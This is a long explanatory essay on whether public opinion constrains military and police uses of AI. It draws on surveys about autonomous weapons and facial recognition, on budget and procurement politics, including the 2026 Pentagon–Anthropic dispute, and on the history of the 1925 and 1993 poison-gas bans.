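# Does public opinion constrain military and security uses of AI?

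## How public opinion can reach a decision about weapons or surveillance

Armed forces, police departments and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, suggest targets, guide drones, match faces and track licence plates. Much of this is decision support, in which software analyses data or proposes a target and a person decides whether to strike. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Systems with a human in the loop fall between the two and cannot act until a person approves. Most survey respondents are uneasy about machines that kill without human control, and many are uneasy about AI that watches citizens. That unease may or may not change what governments buy and deploy, or what companies agree to sell them.

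In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an average of 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). This was apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

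The contrast is a little less stark than it looks, because the money would pay for many kinds of drones, and people may go on directing a good share of them. Survey answers also depend on the wording. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in nine countries about a defensive system that destroys enemy units on its own, and average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. Still, majorities against a weapon can coexist with a record request for the technology behind it, and explaining why requires tracing how public opinion can reach a decision.

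### What counts as a constraint

Public opinion constrains a decision when it blocks, delays or limits a use that would otherwise have gone ahead, or makes that use harder for officials to pursue. Opinion blocks a use when a government goes without a weapon it wanted, or a police chief without a camera network. Delay can also matter a good deal to an army, which may have to fight without a drone that arrives ten years late. Opinion limits a use when the system goes ahead under restrictions, such as a rule that a person must approve each strike. In other cases, officials get what they wanted but may lose votes or have to find a new supplier.

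The condition that the use "would otherwise have gone ahead" matters most. A government makes only a symbolic gesture when it renounces a weapon it never meant to build, or issues a statement of principle that leaves every existing plan in place. In 2019, for example, ten European governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, but none was working for new international law on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2019) complained when it published a poll of their citizens.

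Some legislation is hard to classify as a constraint. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment and a set of prohibited uses. The same bill would create a four-star command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The limits would constrain the Pentagon today only if they ruled out something it wanted to do. If they copied current practice, they would still prevent a later defence secretary from dropping the rules without Congress. A bill approved by a committee is also some way from becoming law.

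### Salience, permissive consensus and veto points

Salience is how much people care about an issue compared with others, which affects whether they act or vote on it. A person can tell a pollster that killer robots are wrong and then choose a senator based on the price of petrol. Lawmakers also rank issues. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, voted against that June bill. In the statement Breaking Defense printed, he cited the war in Iran and its cost to drivers as his reasons and did not mention the new drone command.

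Research on foreign policy broadly finds that the public has most influence when an issue is salient and the parties take different sides on it. Salience depends on what people hear. Baum and Potter argue in *Media, Public Opinion, and Foreign Policy in the Age of Trump* that scholars built their models of this process for newspapers and broadcast television, and that the models break down in a fragmented online environment. If so, a weapons programme could become a scandal for one audience while another never hears of it, and a national average of opinion would hide the difference.

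A permissive consensus exists when public opinion is mild or inattentive enough to leave leaders free to decide. European integration is the textbook example. For decades most voters in most member states left the matter to their governments. Then in 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, French voters approved it with only 51 per cent, and leaders could no longer count on indifference. Jungherr and colleagues apply the idea to military AI and describe opinion as "conditionally permissive". They expect constraint to be strongest for fully autonomous lethal force and weaker for other military uses of AI. They note that they measured what citizens think and did not observe how officials, generals or companies respond. Evidence of those responses has to come from the history of particular decisions.

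A veto point is a person or body whose refusal can stop a decision, such as a coalition party, a city council or a sole supplier. Veto points let a fairly small group win, because it only has to sway whoever can refuse. They can also protect a weapon from its critics. In November 2018 the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on especially harmful arms, met to discuss autonomous weapons under a rule of consensus. Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said they would not support negotiations for a new treaty. Their refusal was enough to stall the negotiations, though Amnesty International could point to majorities against the weapons among Russians, South Koreans and Americans.

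### The routes from opinion to decision

Elections and legislatures are the most familiar route. Voters can remove their representatives, and representatives who fear this can withhold money or attach conditions to it long before an election. They have reason to fear it only if voters care enough about the issue and a rival candidate offers something different. When both main parties want a weapon, there may be no such candidate.

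Public opinion can influence a decision more directly under a coalition government. A junior partner can delay a purchase that most of parliament would accept, as Germany's Social Democrats did with armed drones. The opinions that matter are then those of the junior party's members and voters, who may be a modest share of the country, so a national poll is a poor guide to the outcome.

American policing is mostly local, so city councils often decide whether police can use a surveillance technology. Councillors in a smaller city may win their seats by a few hundred votes. Fifty angry residents at a council meeting would be too few to affect a national survey, but they are a large part of what a councillor knows about public opinion.

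Military buyers now also depend on companies whose other customers are schools, hospitals and ordinary subscribers. Those customers can leave, and engineers with scarce skills can refuse the work or resign, so a company may decline a contract or insist on terms. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic still refused to let the military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In a survey for ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, 67 per cent of Americans said that companies have a responsibility to set limits even when the government disagrees. A company's refusal constrains the government only to the extent that other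 companies won't sell it the same thing.

Non-governmental groups can campaign across borders for a treaty. They persuade sympathetic governments to negotiate a ban and hope that the stigma will reach states that never sign. This pressure acts on reputation, so it is slow and cannot compel a state that stays out. Where a forum requires consensus, campaigners may do better to move the talks elsewhere, though they then lose the participation of the states that own the weapons.

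### Where an outsider can intervene in a purchase

Procurement is how a government chooses, contracts for and pays for equipment and services. In the United States, a military service states a need and the Pentagon puts it into a yearly budget request. The armed services committees of the House and Senate then write policy for it, the two appropriations committees provide the money, and both chambers must agree on a text for the president to sign. After that, officials choose a supplier, sign a contract and field the system. Outsiders have the most influence while the committees are at work, because a single amendment can remove a programme or forbid a use. Once the contract is signed, objections come mainly from auditors, journalists, courts and the supplier's own staff. Police purchases are simpler. A chief picks a product, often after a free trial, and the city council approves the contract.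 The council also approves its renewal a few years later, which gives residents a second chance to object. If a grant or a donor pays, the council may never vote.

In Washington too, the way a weapon is funded can matter as much as the size of the public majority that wants to limit it. The Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion of the $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority and that Congress first used for defence in 2025. Lawmakers have less say over such money once they have voted for it. In June 2026 Representative Rosa DeLauro proposed putting the $152 billion in defence funds from the 2025 package under the same oversight and conditions as ordinary appropriations, but the House Appropriations Committee rejected her amendment by 32 votes to 27, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

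### Mass opinion, campaigns and employees

People who write about this subject often fail to distinguish between poll answers from a cross-section of the public, the demands of an organised campaign, and the views of a supplier's employees. The Ipsos survey is an example of how easily the first two are confused. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned it. Human Rights Watch (2021) then announced the result with a second figure, 75 per cent opposed, which it calculated by excluding everyone without a firm opinion, and said that public concerns were "telling political leaders to act now". The respondents had said that they opposed a kind of weapon, and the campaign added the call for urgent action.

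Groups with a stake in the subject sponsor much of the polling in this field. ITIF and the advocacy group ARI (2026) both paid for surveys during the Anthropic dispute. ARI's pollster asked about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in a single question, so the result does not show which of the two worried the 66 per cent who wanted safeguards. Sponsorship shapes which questions pollsters ask and when, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

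Employees exert a different kind of pressure. Three thousand signatures represent a tiny share of a country of 340 million people, but they matter a great deal to a company that needs the engineers who signed. Staff also tend to know what the system does, and they can act without waiting for an election. A petition inside a technology company is therefore no evidence that the public cares, nor does a lopsided poll show that anyone will resign. Campaigns sometimes succeed with only mild public support if they target people who can block the decision.

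### Four questions for each case

A ban or a cancelled contract that follows a public outcry may have other causes. The same four questions help to determine whether the outcry influenced the decision, in cases as different as poison gas in 1925 and a city's surveillance cameras a century later.

1. What did the public want, and how strongly? Polls from before the decision are worth more than polls from after it, and behaviour such as votes or resignations is worth more than either. Strength includes whether a view survives a counter-argument. In a survey by Gallup, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53 per cent supported it if other countries did so first.

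2. Who decided, and what could opinion cost them? The answer should name a person or body and a loss: a seat, a coalition, a contract, a team of engineers. If nobody with the power to refuse stood to lose anything, opinion probably did little, however large the majority.

3. What did they decide, and did it last? A pause that ends when the headlines do is a short delay. A treaty that members leave when a neighbour turns dangerous constrained them only in safer years.

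4. What rival explanation fits as well? Armies readily give up weapons of low military value. Governments hold back from some weapons through deterrence, because an enemy could answer in kind. Cost ends many programmes that nobody protested against. With companies, one has to ask about a substitute supplier, since a firm's refusal may leave the government with the same system from somebody else.

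The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group shows why the last question is necessary. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, but sought only $1 billion of it through the ordinary budget and the rest through reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would provide that $1 billion in full, more than four times the previous year's sum, so the gap between the request and the bill does not show that lawmakers heeded the polls. By August, none of the three committees that had marked up the request had dealt with the reconciliation part, and several Republicans doubted that a $350 billion package could pass, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The objections concerned the budget process. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department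 of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) recommended more money for drones, among other priorities, while criticising "one-time infusions of cash".

A refusal would not necessarily stop the purchases either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the extra money the department would give up some of its most sophisticated weapons to buy low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). However, Breaking Defense noted in April that later reconciliation bills would have poor prospects if Democrats regained a chamber of Congress in the November elections. An election could therefore cut spending on autonomous weapons even if hardly anyone voted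 with them in mind.

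## What surveys find about AI weapons and AI surveillance

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed adults in the United States about autonomous weapons, and about 55 per cent opposed their use. Campaigners for a ban argue that if most people reject such weapons, using them would violate the Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions and forbids means of warfare that offend the "dictates of public conscience". Experts disagree about how to interpret the clause, but appeals to public conscience have driven negotiations on other weapons, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka.

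Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, took Carpenter's survey as his starting point in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He gave respondents scenarios in which autonomous weapons did a military job better than the alternatives, and opposition weakened substantially. Carpenter criticised the article in a blog post. Horowitz replied a week later in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), where he called her survey "path-breaking" but maintained that people's answers depend on the context.

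Part of the dispute is about what survey questions measure when they give no context. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that such questions may record general pacifism, since someone who dislikes every air strike will also dislike one whose target a machine picks. The questions also describe only one option, so respondents can't compare an autonomous drone with the alternatives a commander might have, such as a piloted drone or a platoon.

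In 2018 Ipsos told 18,795 adults in 26 countries that lethal autonomous weapons would choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, and asked how they felt about using them in war. Overall 61 per cent opposed this and 22 per cent supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Support reached half only in India, where 37 per cent were opposed. Israelis were evenly split, with 41 per cent on each side. Opposition was higher in China (60 per cent) than in Great Britain (54 per cent) or the United States (52 per cent). About a quarter of Americans and Britons took neither side.

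These numbers hardly moved over the next two years. By December 2020, 21 per cent of people polled in 28 countries supported the weapons and 17 per cent were not sure, Human Rights Watch reported. The organisation's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) presented the 2018 result as a sign that public expectations of governments were rising. But the 2018 poll added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, which Ipsos had left out in 2017, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. The three polls are better evidence that a majority consistently opposed the weapons than that opposition was growing.

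### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

In 2020 Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. About 66 per cent believed that handing lethal decisions to machines would "cross a moral line", and about 53 per cent agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. In another survey, 42 per cent of opponents worried about technical malfunctions. People who fear mistakes could change sides once the machines make fewer of them than humans do, but better technology probably won't persuade those who object on principle.

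Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tried to separate these motives with a survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different wordings or scenarios to see how the change affects their answers. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine that their country had joined a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose computer program did. Either might kill civilians.

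One group received no further information. A second group read that, according to data from earlier operations, the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. A third group read that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to make that mistake, and a fourth read that it was much more likely. The last group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. Everyone then chose the drone they wanted the commander to use.

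With no information about accuracy, only 7 per cent of respondents chose the autonomous drone over the piloted one. Hearing that the two were equally accurate doubled the odds of choosing it, and hearing that the piloted drone was modestly worse raised those odds roughly tenfold again. These ratios imply that about 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60 per cent when it was slightly safer. A much larger safety advantage made no significant further difference. The same calculation implies that about a third of respondents still chose the piloted drone with that larger advantage.

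A weapon taboo is a widely shared belief that a kind of weapon is illegitimate whatever its military use. Autonomy does not seem to have been taboo for most of these respondents, since a single sentence about accuracy changed their choice. The remaining third may hold something closer to a taboo. Some respondents also showed signs of a reluctance that accuracy does not explain. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone had about a 55 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, against about 37 per cent for the piloted one, but those who thought the risks equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Similarly, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found that Americans ranked some types of older weapons below others even when expected casualties were the same.

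In the experiment, promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone, although accountability comes up constantly in diplomatic debates. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it harder to assign legal accountability when an autonomous drone killed civilians, and 55 per cent said the same of moral responsibility. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

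The evidence on dignity is mixed. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that such technology "dehumanizes" its targets and reduces them to data points, according to Lushenko's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025). Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka went back to 836 of their respondents a month later and asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate a prisoner's dignity more seriously. People who scored high on these questions were likelier to want a human pilot, but many of them gave up that preference after reading that the piloted drone was modestly more dangerous to civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between death by a piloted drone and death by an autonomous one, although 41 per cent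 thought the autonomous killing less ethical.

The design probably makes opinion look more flexible than it would be in a real controversy, because respondents had to accept the accuracy figures as facts. In a war, the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer, and critics would dispute them. The 7 per cent also cannot be compared with the 22 per cent who supported the weapons in the Ipsos poll, because respondents had to choose between two drones and could prefer the piloted one without strongly objecting to the other. The sample came from an online platform whose users are younger, more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole, and the researchers' quotas only partly corrected for this.

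Still, the experiment suggests that campaigners take a risk by relying on the danger of accidents. That argument may win support quickly, but it would lose force if the machines became more accurate than people. The three researchers recommend combining it with the moral argument, which at least some respondents accept however well the machines perform.

### Rivals, threats and terrorists

The best-known example of a threat effect comes from Gallup's 2025 poll, reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed autonomous weapons first, support for the weapons rose from 39 to 53 per cent and opposition fell from 48 to 32. The share with no opinion barely changed, so the shift came mostly from people who had initially been opposed.

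In the same research, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so many voters probably assume already that rivals are building these weapons. The 53 per cent may therefore be the more useful figure for a politician. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation concerned with technological competition. Axios noted in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) that the question about other countries matches the way American defence officials describe a race with China, though the term in Gallup's report is only "other nations".

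In an experiment with 2,500 Americans, described in *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) found that telling people other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons. The effect appeared whether those countries were rivals or allies, which somewhat weakens the idea that fear alone explains it. Learning that a friendly government is building a weapon may make the weapon seem respectable, or make abstaining seem pointless. The researchers, however, interpret their results as a sign that security concerns can override opposition.

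Competition from other countries did not change how much respondents supported international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their own country to have AI weapons and also want a treaty that limits every country, much as many supporters of nuclear deterrence also support arms control. A government could therefore cite public opinion to justify buying AI weapons, and campaigners could cite it to support treaty negotiations.

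Support also rises with the stakes in a scenario. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that average support for autonomous weapons in American samples from 2018 and 2020 was 2.03 on the researchers' scale, and rose to 2.31 when the situation was described as highly important to national security. Support for using AI in cyber defence was much higher, so the military setting alone does not explain the low scores for autonomous weapons.

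Most of these experiments took place in the United States, and many used terrorists as the target, as the Nigerian scenario did. That choice of target may have inflated support, since people may object less to a robot killing terrorists than to one killing other enemies. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

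Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about risk moved opinion in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The finding on risk is more valuable because it suggests that Americans are not unusual in the flexibility of their views. The finding on enemies is less conclusive because an aggressive state is also an unsympathetic target. Respondents might still object to an autonomous strike in a war they thought unjust, or against an enemy they did not regard as the aggressor.

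Surveys disagree about whether younger or older Americans are more supportive of AI weapons. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* found in 2017 that 41 per cent of those under 35 supported using autonomous weapons, against 28 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. In 2025 Vigers and Lall, reporting Gallup data, found more support among older adults than younger ones, and also among men and Republicans. Ipsos asked about using the weapons and Gallup about developing them, which may explain part of the reversal. The reversal is still a reason to distrust predictions that opposition will fade as a generation raised with AI grows up.

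### Six military uses in nine countries

Autonomous killing is a small part of what armies do with AI. To study opinion on the rest, Jungherr and colleagues had Ipsos survey 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. Three were lethal: identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Each list is ordered from the use in which the machine does the least work to the one in which it does the most.

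The same people also rated, again from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with general principles, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the average ratings for three of the six uses and for that principle.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Identifying air-strike targets | Destroying enemy units autonomously | "Machines should never" decide on life and death |
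|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, though only the British average was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (The article gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) An average near 4 can also hide disagreement. Answers to the autonomous item varied widely in Britain and the United States, which suggests many firm opponents and many firm supporters. They varied much less in China and Taiwan.

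Identifying targets for air strikes is decision support, and it scored well above the midpoint everywhere. Americans rated it only 0.37 points below analyzing satellite photographs. Armed forces already use AI for this kind of work, and the survey shows little sign that the public wants to stop it. However, the researchers classify the item about suggesting attack options as human-in-the-loop, though its wording does not mention that a person must approve each attack, so some respondents may have imagined more human control than others.

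The first three columns seem to conflict with the last. Americans agreed very strongly, at 6.05, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, but gave a system that kills without human intervention a slightly favourable 4.31. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The item on the system describes a defensive weapon that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", with no mention of civilians or of attacking anyone's territory. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that this is a milder case than the offensive weapons campaigners have in mind. The wording of the statements of principle, in contrast, encourages opposition, because all three ask people to agree with a moral objection and respondents tend to agree with statements that sound decent.

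The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support for the six military uses, compared with 0.17 for a hawkish outlook, the second-strongest predictor. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relationship with support for military AI as a whole. But people whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, while people whose optimism about AI was one standard deviation higher rated it 0.74 points higher.

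Also contrary to expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI, including job losses and threats to humanity, were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may have reasoned that if a technology is dangerous, their own army should have it, or they may simply have regarded AI as important, for good and ill. The survey was conducted only once and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

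Comparisons between countries need some care because the researchers' checks suggest that people in different countries use the rating scale slightly differently. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

The averages also leave out "cannot assess" answers, the rate of which ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. Of the 9,000 respondents, 1,097 rated none of the six uses. They were more likely to be women, older or less educated, and they tended to hold stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy. The averages in the table are therefore likely to be a little more favourable than the views of the whole sample.

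### Facial recognition, phone tracking and police data

People judge surveillance largely by its target. For example, in a 2019 survey of four countries, 48 per cent of British respondents accepted facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to a database. In the same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that around 70 per cent of the British public supported police use of the technology in criminal investigations, according to the UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*. The samples and methods differed, but mentioning criminal investigations probably raises support by many percentage points.

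*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, reports that acceptance in that four-country survey was highest in China at 67 per cent, followed by the United States at 50, the United Kingdom at 48 and Germany at 38. In another survey covered by the review, almost 70 per cent of respondents supported using mobile phones to track a person who seemed likely to commit a crime, but opponents outnumbered supporters when the targets were people at protests, public events or polling places. *Public perceptions of facial recognition use by police in Canada* reports the same pattern for facial recognition among residents surveyed in and around Toronto. They largely approved of its use for serious incidents or to identify a particular suspect, and felt uncomfortable about its use for minor incidents.

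These distinctions matter because the same equipment can serve different purposes. A camera network that a city buys to find murderers can also film a demonstration, and residents who supported the purchase may oppose that use. Polls that ask only about serious crime will therefore overstate support for the system as the police eventually use it.

The nine-country survey of 2026 asked about military uses and six police uses: live facial recognition, border surveillance, monitoring of public spaces, automated searches of evidence, crime prediction, and the identification of suspects by combining data from several sources. Americans were on average the least accepting of the police uses, followed by the British, while Chinese respondents were the most accepting (Jungherr 2026, *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*). Americans ranked fourth from the bottom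 on the military uses, so they seem warier of the police than of the armed forces.

Germany shows the opposite pattern. It was clearly the least accepting of the four countries in 2019, but its average for police AI in 2026 was among the higher ones in Europe. The first survey asked only about facial recognition and the second asked about six police tools, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. Jungherr takes Germany's results as evidence that the image of a uniformly sceptical German public is too simple.

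The belief that AI is beneficial again strongly predicted support. Trust in the police and courts and concern about crime were also factors. Jungherr concludes that views on police AI do not simply reflect attitudes to privacy, and that the media and political elites may overstate public resistance, especially when a technology is new. This is a fair reading of the average responses, but city councils hear mainly from the minority with strong objections.

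In a representative American survey from 2020, people who watched more television, and more crime programmes in particular, were also more supportive of police facial recognition. Watching Fox News, a channel with a largely conservative audience, predicted support for using it to monitor protests. This divide concerned protesters specifically, and whether people see a protest as a threat depends a good deal on who is protesting.

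### Two American polls during the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into the news together, and two organisations commissioned Morning Consult polls on these issues. The earlier poll, for the technology think tank ITIF, surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February, while the Pentagon was issuing ultimatums to Anthropic. Morning Consult summarised the result in the title of its memo, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026).

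The poll asked how concerned people were about various uses of AI, including weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves. AI-driven misinformation was very concerning to 56 per cent of respondents, including 62 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, a small gap by the standards of American politics. Gallup's respondents had divided more visibly along party lines over whether to develop AI-enabled weapons, perhaps because that question was about military strength, on which the parties have long-standing positions.

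The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned the other poll. Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults between 6 and 8 March, after the Pentagon had barred the use of Anthropic's model. ARI announced the result as *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). ARI was not a neutral observer. The week before, its vice-president for policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

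Two clients with different purposes obtained broadly similar results from the same pollster within a fortnight, which is reassuring. But both questionnaires made agreement easy. Respondents asked about surveillance without a warrant learn from the question that a legal safeguard is missing, and few people will object to "limits" in the abstract. The margin of error of two percentage points in both polls accounts for sampling error but not for the effect of question wording, which shifted answers by 14 points in the Gallup poll.

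These majority answers are consistent with one another. The same American could want limits on autonomous weapons, favour developing them if China does, approve of AI that picks targets for a human pilot, and support phone tracking for suspected criminals but oppose it at protests. Officials and campaigners can each claim her support by choosing which question to cite.

### From answers to behaviour

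The surveys measure which way people lean on a question the interviewer has just raised. They are a much weaker measure of how much the issue matters to people, since answering a poll requires no sacrifice like the salary an engineer loses by resigning in protest. The large share who could not assess military AI suggests that many people have no settled view to act on.

The surveys are better at identifying which uses could provoke opposition. A government that openly announced fully autonomous killing, or facial recognition at protests, would run a higher risk than one that bought software to sort satellite images. The experiments, which have so far tested only reactions to hypothetical events, also suggest what would change opinion. Because opinion depends so heavily on beliefs about errors, a well-publicised accident in which an autonomous weapon killed civilians would probably increase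 opposition, and evidence that a rival had fielded such weapons would probably reduce it.

Governments can also accommodate this kind of opinion fairly easily. If people object to killing "without human intervention", officials can have a person approve each strike, and most of the unease measured in these polls no longer applies. But that person may not have the time and information to refuse. Jungherr and colleagues point out that time pressure and complexity may make oversight in combat more formal than meaningful. Few respondents can judge this from a one-sentence description, so public opinion may lead to a rule requiring human approval without ensuring that the person approving can exercise much judgment.

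Leaders may respond to the opinions recorded in polls even when voters would never have acted on those opinions. In experiments that Allison and colleagues cite, politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing opinion data, and public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. The British government similarly says it surveyed the public on facial recognition because its police forces work on the principle of policing by consent, and ministers wanted to know whether the technology would erode confidence.

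More speculatively, Jungherr and colleagues expect political support for military AI to follow public opinion of AI in general. If people judge military systems mainly by whether they think AI is good for society, then job losses from AI or a chatbot scandal could reduce support for military AI even if the weapons stayed the same, and a popular medical application could increase it. To test this, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly as opinion of AI changed.

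## Poison gas: public revulsion and the bans of 1925 and 1993

Surveys about autonomous weapons mostly record reactions to hypothetical strikes, but we can study more than a century of real decisions about poison gas. In that time, opponents of gas won two treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, let about 160 tons of chlorine drift from more than 6,000 steel cylinders over the French trenches. The Allies called the attack an atrocity and then used gas themselves. By the end of the war a quarter of the artillery shells on both sides contained chemicals, according to the International Churchill Society (2022). The disarmament blog The Trench describes gas as so common at the front by 1918 that soldiers lived in it permanently and regarded it as a nuisance, but the wider public was horrified by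 it.

### What the Geneva Protocol left out

The victors repeated a pre-war ban on gas in the Treaty of Versailles. In 1922 American diplomats put a similar clause into a treaty that also regulated submarines, and the Senate approved it without a dissenting vote. France objected to the submarine rules, so the treaty never took effect. Three years later, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. The French suggested banning its use instead, and the Poles asked to include bacteriological weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the Geneva Protocol.

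The drafters appealed directly to public opinion, writing in the preamble that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned gas. The ban itself was narrow. Governments promised not to use gas in war against others that had made the same promise. They could still develop, manufacture and store it, and nobody would inspect them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the promise would lapse if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it, so in effect they had agreed only not to use gas first.

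### The American lobby against ratification

The United States started the negotiations but stayed outside the protocol for fifty years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended ratification in 1926, but the full Senate never voted. Senators blocked ratification although most people believed gas warfare was immoral, according to the reference entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*.

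Opponents of ratification were far better organised. General Amos Fries, head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, campaigned alongside the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups, according to the online history *U.S. Ratification Failure*. The opponents also had a lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, whose sole purpose was to prevent ratification. Supporters had nothing comparable, according to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*.

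The lobby mainly argued that gas was humane. Opponents of the protocol often pointed out that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Committee, called gas the "least cruel" weapon of the war. But General John Pershing, the wartime commander of American forces in France, wrote to the Senate that gas could poison whole populations. The senators who supported the protocol were more timid than Pershing. They mostly gave assurances that ratification would not stop the country from preparing to fight with gas, Meselson found. After one day of debate they withdrew the protocol, fearing defeat.

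The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, asked President Coolidge to drop the protocol, arguing that the country should never go to war with its hands tied, according to the newspaper report *Poison Gas*, published at the time. But a congressman who belonged to the Legion told the House that 90 per cent of the members at any post would vote for the treaty. If he was right, the organisation's leaders had more influence on senators than its members did.

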